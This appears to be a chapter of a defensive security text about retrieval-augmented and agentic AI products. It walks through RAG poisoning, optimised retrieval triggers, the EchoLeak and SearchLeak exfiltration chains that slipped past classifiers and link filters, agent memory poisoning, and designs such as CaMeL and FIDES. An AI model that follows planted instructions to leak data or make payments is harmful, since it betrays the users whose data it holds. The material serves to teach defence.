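Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* how few planted texts an attacker needs. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. Each planted text has to be similar enough to the question for the search to find it, and convincing enough for the model to repeat the answer. To make the text similar, Zou and colleagues opened it with the question itself. To make it convincing, they added a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated the false answer as fact. The passage contained no instructions, so a classifier that looks for prompt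 injection would have little to detect.

The team planted five such texts for each question in collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, and the pipeline retrieved five passages at a time. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the pipeline gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the 100 questions tested on each collection. A large collection offers little protection because a planted text only has to rank above the other passages on the same subject. Rewording the questions and filtering out unpredictable text did not stop the attack.

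These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and the test favored the attacker. In the smallest collection, 96% of the passages given to the model were planted, so it rarely received a correct one.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text per question, fewer than earlier attacks. One version of the attack describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as its update, so passages containing the correct answer seem to confirm the planted text.

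*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. On a standard set of questions, adding more correct texts about each one cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and that of the more resilient version of CorruptRAG from 88% to 50%. Programs meant to detect planted texts made almost no difference. A shop that covers its returns policy in several articles is therefore somewhat safer than one with a single page, but it has to keep the articles consistent.

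Rerankers also help, even without training to resist attacks. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested one with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They added the question to every candidate passage before ranking, so that repeating the question gave a planted text no advantage. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%.

The team then wrote texts to suit the reranker. Each one gave the false answer immediately, sounded authoritative, added plausible context and kept to the subject. These texts succeeded 63% of the time. Changing about five characters in each, chosen by testing on the reranker, raised the success rate to 72.2%. With one planted text per question instead of five, the rate was still 58.6%. Good help articles share these four traits, so the shop could hardly penalise that style without hiding its own pages.

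Yang and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A stronger model might detect that one passage contradicts four others. It would be less likely to detect a false claim about something only the shop knows, such as this week's delivery times, if the planted passage is the only one on the subject.

An attacker who plants an instruction has a harder time getting the search to return it. A command to send out passwords, for example, does not match a customer's question about delivery times. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions in 11 collections, and the search never returned one for a natural question.

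They solved the problem by putting a short string of tokens in front of the instruction. To find the string, their program generates many random ones and measures how close each brings the text to the expected question. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the vectors of the question and the text, and the result is closer to 1 the more closely their directions match. The program keeps the best strings, generates new ones that resemble them, and repeats. The attacker needs only paid access to the embedding model, which cost as little as 21 cents per question. With these strings, the search returned the planted text almost every time across eight embedding models.

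In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email made GPT-4o leak the user's login keys in over 80% of trials. The best models of 2026 would probably refuse many such instructions, but a better model doesn't stop the search from returning them.

### Limiting the influence of one document

A pipeline can also be designed so that a single bad passage has little effect. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups and runs the model separately on each. In one version, the software then counts how many answers contain each keyword and gives the model only the frequent keywords for its final reply. If ten passages form ten groups, an attacker who controls one passage can raise a keyword's count by no more than one.

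This limit allowed Xiang and colleagues to prove that some answers would withstand an attack, instead of only testing attacks. For 38% of a set of questions about recent news, they proved that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, provided that the attacker controlled only a few passages (usually one in ten). The proof requires useful genuine passages to outnumber the planted ones. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary pipeline.

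When Yang and colleagues tested RobustRAG, their attack still succeeded 69.2% of the time. This does not contradict the proof, because the planted passages outnumbered the honest ones in the vote. The researchers had planted five texts, and without the defence these filled about 4.2 of the five retrieval places. A rival defence, TrustRAG, reduced the success rate to 48.0%. Both defences slowed the system, from about two seconds per answer to ten with TrustRAG and 15 with RobustRAG.

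RobustRAG would suit a product that searches the web, where many independent pages answer the same question. The shop often has only one correct article on a subject, which isn't enough to outvote a planted passage. A simpler rule is to let each sender supply at most one passage per reply, although an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

### Keeping one customer's data from another

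A search engine ranks passages by relevance, so a question about a cracked kettle can retrieve a stranger's email about one. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured how often ranking by relevance alone leaks data. They gave three invented departments 100 documents each in a shared pipeline, then had users in one department ask for another's documents. Without access checks, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, but none did when the pipeline checked access on every query.

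They also tried 90 prompt injections, such as messages posing as an administrator's instructions. These obtained forbidden passages 62% to 80% of the time without the checks and never with them. The database applies the filter before the model receives anything, so the wording of the request makes no difference. Arceo and Narsing work for Red Hat, which supports the software they tested, but the result follows from the design and should hold elsewhere. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to each search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

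The filter has to be part of the search. In one set-up, the software fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then discarded those the user wasn't allowed to see. It found everything the user should have seen when the database held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of it when the database held 50,000, because nearly all the passages it fetched belonged to other departments. Filtering afterwards leaks nothing, but it makes the product almost useless, and a developer under pressure might respond by switching the filter off.

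The checks should also run on the company's server, since a user can alter an app on their own device to skip them. They depend on a login system that identifies the user correctly and on accurate ownership labels. The shop therefore should not open a customer's records based only on the "From" line of an email, which anyone can forge.

Access checks do not cover what a model learned in training. The shop's fine-tuned model could reproduce a customer's address from an old ticket without retrieving anything. Removing names and addresses from the tickets before fine-tuning is the better remedy. Access checks also do not stop a hostile document that the user is allowed to read.

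Many companies keep vectors in one database and permissions in another, and have to synchronise the two. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, trace leaks between customers to this arrangement. When they put everything into a single PostgreSQL database and tested it with 50,000 documents, the leaks disappeared and searches limited to one customer's data took 74% less time. With a single database, the shop can also change an email's owner, or delete the email, in one operation.

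Separate indexes give stronger protection than a filter, because a query sent to one index cannot return anything from another, even if a programmer forgets the filter. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites Amazon's advice to use either separate indexes or filters that divide one index by customer. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports a test of physically separated departments in which no attack prompt extracted another department's data. The drawback is cost, which grows with the number of customers instead of with use, according to Arceo and Narsing. If the shop sells its assistant to other retailers, each retailer should have its own index. For the individual customers of one shop, a filter enforced by the database is probably enough.

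Vectors need their own protection. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an attacker who has the vectors can reconstruct approximate text or find out whether a particular document is in the index, and permissions on the original text don't prevent this. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval, found few defences that work on the vectors themselves. The shop should therefore give its vectors the same access restrictions as the emails and delete both together, including any copies used for testing.

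### Approval and labels at the entrance

The shop can ask a second member of staff to approve each help article before it enters the index. The software then records the author, the approver, the date and a hash of the approved text, and indexes only that version. This stops outsiders from planting an article, but a dishonest employee still can if the approver is careless, and an employee may unknowingly copy hidden text along with a paragraph from a website.

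Nobody can approve a thousand emails a day, so each email instead gets a provenance label that records the sender, the date and that nobody has checked the contents. When the software splits an email into passages, every passage should inherit the label. The label is useful if code acts on it, for example by excluding unchecked text from any search about the shop's policy. If the software only prints "unverified" in the prompt, the protection depends on how the model responds.

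The label should also record which embedding model produced the vector. Vectors from different models are not comparable, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that changing the model invalidates earlier similarity scores without raising an error. The shop might then fail to retrieve its own approved article and answer from a worse source.

### EchoLeak

Access checks would not have prevented EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their own emails and files. The victim was entitled to read everything Copilot retrieved, including the attacker's email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack crossed successive trust boundaries.

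The attack began with an email from outside the company. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the attacker had phrased them as a request to the human recipient, and the classifier missed them. Copilot could then search the email along with its other material.

Later the employee asked Copilot a question about work. The pipeline retrieved the email and placed it in the same prompt as confidential documents, so an outsider's text could influence how Copilot handled internal data. The email contained instructions for Copilot to put sensitive details into the address of an image and not to mention the email.

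Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers. The filter recognised the usual link notation but missed an alternative one, so the address reached the employee's screen. The browser then tried to load the image at that address without a click.

The remaining safeguard was a content security policy, a list of sites from which a web page may load material. It blocked the attacker's server, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser passed Teams an address on the attacker's server that contained the confidential details, and Teams delivered them by fetching that address.

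Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that companies can reportedly exclude outside messages from some of its searches.

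### Links and images in the answer

In a post on its defences, Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones such as blocking images and untrusted links, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible. However, their guarantee covers only the attack routes that the developers have closed.

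Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack similar to EchoLeak, a year later. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot treats part of that address as a prompt. Copilot then searches the victim's mailbox and writes an image address containing data such as the title of an email with a security code. Microsoft made images harmless only after the answer was complete, but the browser requested this one while the answer was still appearing. The request got past the list of permitted sites because the list included Bing, whose image search fetches any address it receives. Microsoft fixed the flaw. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another leak through a crafted address, which Varonis found and Microsoft patched in August.

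Varonis advises developers to clean output before the browser displays it, and to check whether any permitted site runs a service that fetches addresses supplied by users. The shop can be stricter because its replies need few links. The model could give the number of a help article, and the software would add the link and delete every other web address and all images. The attacker's message from March, which sends customers to a fake page that asks for card details, would then lose its link.

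This control does not check whether the reply is true, so a planted passage could still give customers a false telephone number. It also does not block other ways for data to leave the product, such as a tool that sends messages. Microsoft notes that even the choice of whether to call a tool can reveal one bit of information to an attacker who can observe the result.

### Memory is an index that the agent writes

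Long-term memory is also a retrieval store, but its documents are the product's own output. If the assistant reads a hostile email on Monday and saves a note about it, it can retrieve the note on Friday without the email. The note may then look like something the shop established itself.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the attack into three stages. The product has to save the attacker's information, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. The success rate for one stage can overstate how often the whole attack works. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), for example, reports how often an attack plants a memory, and then how often a planted memory influences a later answer. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate for the whole attack. If they were 90% and 60%, it would work 54% of the time.

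In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three stages. Their attacker controls only a document that the user shows to the assistant, and tries to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, such as a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain site. They tested 700 combinations of document and false memory, using documents ranging from news articles to legal filings. The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 saved 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions.

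Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack changed the assistant's behaviour in conversation 41.0% to 73.9% of the time. Some defences reduced the number of false memories saved, but they worked unevenly across models and against adaptive attacks. A separate memory manager also makes it harder to time a defence, because it may process the text after the conversation ends, when a filter on the live conversation can no longer help.

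Attackers can sometimes poison memory simply by using the product. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack of this kind that planted over 95% of its entries. Moderation and sanitising failed to stop it because the entries looked like plausible reasoning. The tests were run in largely idealised conditions, so the rate in a real product may be lower. Such attacks are most dangerous where many users share one memory.

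In 2026 Cisco researchers described a compromise of the memory in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls MemoryTrap. The user asked the agent to set up a software project and approved the installation of a package. Code in the package overwrote the agent's memory files for every project. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those files into its system prompt, where they had the same authority as the developer's own instructions. In Cisco's demonstration, the agent then advised the user to keep a secret key in a shared source file and gave no warning. The package also changed the computer's settings so that memory would turn back on if the user disabled it.

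Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it trusts the computer's user and any program running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. This position is reasonable, since an attacker who can already run code on a computer can do plenty of damage without touching the agent's memory. But poisoned advice is harder to notice than a deleted file, and one poisoned memory can spread to other users and agents, as Idan Habler of Cisco explains in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026).

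Giving memories an expiry date limits how long a planted one remains stored, but doesn't prevent an attack that succeeds before then. That date should depend on the original source, because an agent that summarises an old note into a new one would otherwise extend the expiry date. For the shop, a form with a few fixed fields would be safer than free text. The assistant could save a customer's preferred language and open ticket number for 90 days, and the software would reject anything else. An attacker could still cause a wrong entry, but could not store a paragraph of instructions.

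### Two indexes for the shop

The shop can now replace its single index with one for approved help articles and another for customers' emails. The email index is divided by customer account and keeps each email for a year after it arrives. The table shows what the software may retrieve for four questions.

| Question | Help articles | The customer's own emails | Other customers' emails |
|---|---|---|---|
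| "How long do I have to return a kettle?" | Yes | No | No |
| "What did you tell me about my kettle last week?" | No | Yes | No |
| "My kettle arrived cracked. Can I have a refund?" | Yes, for the rules | Yes, for the history of the complaint | No |
| A member of staff asks how many customers have reported cracked kettles | No | Not applicable | Yes, in a separate tool that cannot send messages or pay refunds |

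The model can choose which index to search, but the shop's code adds the customer's account number to every email search, and the model's output can't change that number. At worst, a bad choice puts a customer's own old emails into an answer about policy.

This stops the message that an attacker sends in March from reaching another customer in June, because a search to answer that customer's question never covers the attacker's emails. It also blocks some useful knowledge. If one customer finds a way to stop a kettle leaking, the assistant cannot pass it on until a member of staff writes it up as an article, preferably in their own words.

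The customer who forwards a courier's email with hidden text is still at risk, because that email belongs in the customer's own part of the index. The software can delete the hidden text and leave the email out when it retrieves documents for policy questions. But the email the assistant is answering is always in the prompt, whatever the indexes contain, and in the cracked kettle example that prompt can lead to a payment.

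## Can a product be designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger an action?

A team can build a product in which untrusted text cannot trigger an action if it limits what the product does. The model may still follow an injected instruction, but the software around it does not automatically carry out the model's output. In published tests, these designs stopped nearly every attack, though the protected agents usually finished fewer tasks. False statements in untrusted text can still mislead these agents.

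*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the agent's replies, because a link in a reply can leak data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to meet this standard reliably, so they describe six patterns for more limited agents.

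### Six design patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to send customers a link to their last order or point them to the password settings. An injection in the order record has no effect, because the model never processes the record. The request itself can still push the model towards the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe. The chatbot also fails on any request its developers did not foresee.

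The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add another call, but it can change the body of the email. Calls that look harmless can be dangerous in combination. An agent that plans only to find and move files could move confidential ones to a public drive. The pattern does not suit tasks where one result determines the next step.

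The map-reduce pattern processes each untrusted document in a separate model call that has no access to tools. Each call returns something too short to contain an instruction, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers. For example, to collect this month's invoices, an agent would use a separate call to check whether each file is an invoice, then email the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause itself to be sent, but it cannot change what happens to the other files. RobustRAG similarly protects its answers by running the model separately on groups of passages. The pattern works only if the task can be split up by document.

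Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools. A separate, quarantined model without tools processes untrusted text, which the privileged model never receives. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software stores the address under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can use only that name, and the software fills in the address when it runs the tool. Untrusted text therefore cannot determine which tool is called, but it can still supply a false address. The privileged model also has to plan without access to the documents' contents, which makes some tasks difficult or impossible.

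In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle more complicated tasks than a list of calls. An injection can still alter the text that passes through the program, as with the email to the boss.

Most of these patterns rely on the user being honest. The context-minimisation pattern covers users who are dishonest or who paste in hostile text by mistake. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the software deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone. The message can still distort the query, and the reply can't address anything else the customer wrote.

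### CaMeL

In March 2025, a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a working version of the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose someone on the shop's staff asks CaMeL to send Anna, a customer, the delivery date from the courier's latest email.

1. The privileged model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the date, looks up Anna's address and sends her the date.
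2. An interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, carries out each line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program reaches the courier's email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the date that comes back.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The date, for example, has the courier's email as a source.
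5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that takes the call, its arguments and their labels, and answers "allow" or "deny".

The courier's email might contain hidden instructions to send a copy of the customer list, but no line of the program does that. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new branch.

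According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels and policies deal with data that is false or goes to the wrong person. If the program took Anna's address from the email instead of the customer database, an attacker could supply their own address. A policy can block anything from being sent to an address that came from an outside email.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES chooses its steps one at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. Information-flow control means tracking such labels and using them to decide where data may go. When the software combines x and y, it labels the result as follows:

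integrity(x, y) = T if x and y are both T, otherwise U

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Anna and the staff may read her order record, but only the staff may read an internal note about her suspected fraud. Then only the staff may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks labels before each tool call. A consequential call, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the data that led to it is trusted. A call that sends data can go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. A policy can apply either rule or both.

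With these rules alone, once the model had processed one customer's email, every later decision would count as untrusted and the software would block any consequential call. FIDES avoids this by putting the email in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the email. It can also read the email itself, but its context then becomes untrusted and the software blocks consequential calls.

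Some decisions need only a little information from the hidden text. To find out whether an email asks for a meeting, the agent needs only a yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction. A policy can accept such an answer even though it comes from untrusted text, but an attacker can still make the answer wrong. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

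FIDES tracks data only when it moves directly, so someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may be able to infer a secret. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding most useful calls after the agent had handled anything confidential.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never against FIDES with the checks on. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but left it unable to do much of its work. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent finished without attacks.

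| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks in every area except travel, where the checks had not reduced the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models will not recover all the lost tasks, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

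In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and found that its policies also stopped it from completing many of them. With the policies off, the separation between the two models is the only protection. The table also includes RANDORI, an agent they designed as a safer alternative.

| System | Model | Tasks finished without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
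|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

With so few tasks, each completion rate has a margin of error of about ±20 points or more, so the table cannot show whether RANDORI is more useful than CaMeL without policies. The drop to 37.5% with both models is more informative because it has a clear cause. The policies forbid steps that the tasks require.

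In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, a sensible program for the task would not contain the tool call that the attacker needs, so CaMeL's separation of the two models should defeat the attack without any policy. The separation failed in two runs, both on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, which is the weakness CaMeL was meant to remove.

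RANDORI keeps more of its usefulness by letting the privileged model endorse some data, which means deciding to treat it as trusted before any outside text can influence that decision. Both successful attacks on RANDORI exploited an endorsement. The task was to pay a bill as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the text. Garby and colleagues also gave RANDORI only some of CaMeL's policies, so looser rules partly explain its higher score.

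Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. In real products, an ordinary agent usually has to ask a person before doing anything consequential, but benchmarks don't count these requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted them, using OpenAI's o3-mini. Across the AgentDojo tasks it finished, the ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average, compared with 18.8 for FIDES.

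PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. It finished 59.1% of the tasks without user approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. This saves time, but a user who only skims the email may also approve an eleventh job that an attacker added.

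Architectural defences can also be slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters, because its model has to write a long program, while an ordinary agent only has to name the next tool.

### Gaps in the guarantee

A guarantee of this kind holds only where the software keeps track of the labels. Garby and colleagues found places in CaMeL where it does not. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a customer's secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only when the program changes it, so the flag stays public if the balance is high. An email that depends on the flag can then go out and reveal that the balance is high. Attackers do not write CaMeL's programs, so they would have to wait for one that happened to contain such a gap. RANDORI's guarantee is better supported, because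 Garby and colleagues proved its programming language secure with the proof checker Lean.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical problem in products where one agent gives work to others. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the data as untrusted, but then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

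The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, since an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can write an injection that targets the remaining gap. Agents finished fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the drop was modest with the strongest models.

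Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the model has to plan every click before it sees the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans with a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie banner appearing. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of their steps never ran. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best models.

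Attackers can also exploit the branches in the plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already included closing any cookie banner, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site without departing from its plan. A policy could hardly forbid the click, because the same action might close a banner or delete a file.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

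Many teams will not build an interpreter that tracks labels, but they can check which abilities they have combined in one agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make such an agent fetch the private data and send it out. Willison recommends removing at least one of the three, and has little faith in filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

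The easiest capability to remove is usually sending data outside the product. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the network requests ChatGPT can make. Injected text can still make an answer wrong, but ChatGPT has fewer ways to send data to an attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. For example, an email assistant could process strangers' messages and search a private inbox if a person checked each draft before it was sent.

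The support assistant shows why the broader rule is useful. An attacker can email it and obtain 200 euros in false compensation without stealing any data, so the shop could prevent every data leak and still lose the money. Under Meta's rule, the assistant has all three properties because it processes strangers' emails, can access orders and payments, and pays refunds.

An agent with only two of the properties is not necessarily safe. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm without access to private data. For example, an assistant that could cancel orders but not view them might still cancel a stranger's order. Meta presents its rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection, and says it does not replace least privilege.

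Teams can also wrongly believe they have closed a route for data to leave. Willison describes two such cases from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own service, so researchers had the agent upload a user's files there using an attacker's account key. In the other case, Claude could open only web addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already opened. A researcher's page offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following one link after another. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opens.

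A rule that applies to one session also misses attacks that continue into the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested attacks that leave files in one session for an agent to use in another. The attacks succeeded in 64.7% of runs, even though each session started with an empty conversation. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes enforcing the Rule of Two in software. Once a session has handled untrusted input, that status lasts until the session ends and passes to any helper agents. But this method assumes the software discards the session's memory at the end, and it cannot track data that the agent passes to an unrelated program.

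### The refund assistant rebuilt

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's request, but the support assistant's user is the customer, whose email is untrusted. If the shop gave CaMeL each email as the request, the privileged model would receive the demand for 200 euros as an instruction. The shop would have to use a fixed request of its own, "deal with this complaint", and treat the email as data. CaMeL would then generate much the same program for every email, so the shop's programmers might as well write it once themselves.

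The action-selector pattern fits this job better. The shop still has the code behind its old refund page, which checked each claim against the order. In the rebuilt assistant, the model does little more than fill in that page's form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the same pattern for a similar chatbot at a furniture shop.

The customer logs in first so that the software can identify their orders. The model then receives the email, the customer's order numbers and a list of about ten requests, such as "item arrived damaged", "where is my parcel?" and "something else". Its output must be one request from the list and one of the order numbers. The software rejects any other output and uses ordinary code to handle valid requests.

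The table shows what happens to the email demanding 200 euros under both designs, assuming that the injection works on the model each time. The demand comes below a genuine complaint about the kettle from order 4471.

| Stage | Old assistant | Rebuilt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model's input | System prompt, search results, notes and the email | The email, the list of requests and the customer's order numbers |
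| Order lookup | The record, including the delivery note, goes into the model's input | Code looks up the price, and the model does not run again |
| Model's output | Refund 239 euros on order 4471 | "Item arrived damaged", order 4471 |
| Payment | The payment service pays 239 euros | Code takes the amount from the record and pays 39 euros |
| Reply | The model writes it and may repeat the attacker's text | Code fills in a standard letter |

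The attacker's paragraph has no effect on the payment, because the model's output has no field for an amount. An instruction to pay into another bank account also has no effect, because the code always refunds the card used for the order. An injection in the delivery note never reaches the model.

Hostile text can still make the model choose the wrong item from the list. If an honest customer forwards a courier's email that contains hidden instructions, the model might select "cancel my order" instead of "where is my parcel?". The harm is limited to that customer's own orders, and the shop can prevent most of it by asking the customer to confirm a cancellation.

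This design also makes the assistant less useful. If a customer wants one kettle refunded and the other sent to their sister, a member of staff has to handle it because that request is not on the list. The standard letter will also leave out personal details, such as the kettle having been a wedding present. For general questions, the shop can add a separate model that searches the approved help articles. That model may give a wrong answer, but it cannot pay anyone because it has no access to orders or payments.

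Before building this, the team can sort last month's tickets by hand and count how many fit the list. If nine in ten do, the new design will probably save nearly as much work as the old one. If only half do, the shop may need a longer list, or a dual LLM design with more freedom.

### Someone has to write the policies

The rebuilt assistant needs only a few rules, most of which the refund page already had. A general agent with fifty tools needs a policy for each tool and a label for each kind of data, and a mistake in any policy or label can let an attack through or block legitimate work.

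Labelling is harder in practice than in the published tests. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real team has no list of future attacks. If the shop's developers labelled the whole order database as trusted, they would mistakenly trust the delivery note, which customers write.

Some of this work is becoming easier. Costa and colleagues protected all of AgentDojo's tools with variants and combinations of their two basic rules. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, Microsoft announced in May 2026 that FIDES had become part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The labels there follow the data automatically, but developers still have to choose the first label for each source and decide which tools are consequential.

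People can also review policies and programs by reading them, which they can't do with a model's weights. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's use of Python makes it hard to verify a program before it runs, and *CaMeLoT* adds such verification. Even without it, a colleague can read a ten-line payment policy in a few minutes and notice if it has no upper limit.

### Whether better models make this unnecessary

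One argument against giving up so much usefulness is that the newest models resist prompt injection better. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned for its programming agent, Claude Code, in July 2026. None of 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which combines the model with classifiers. An engineer at Anthropic said the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

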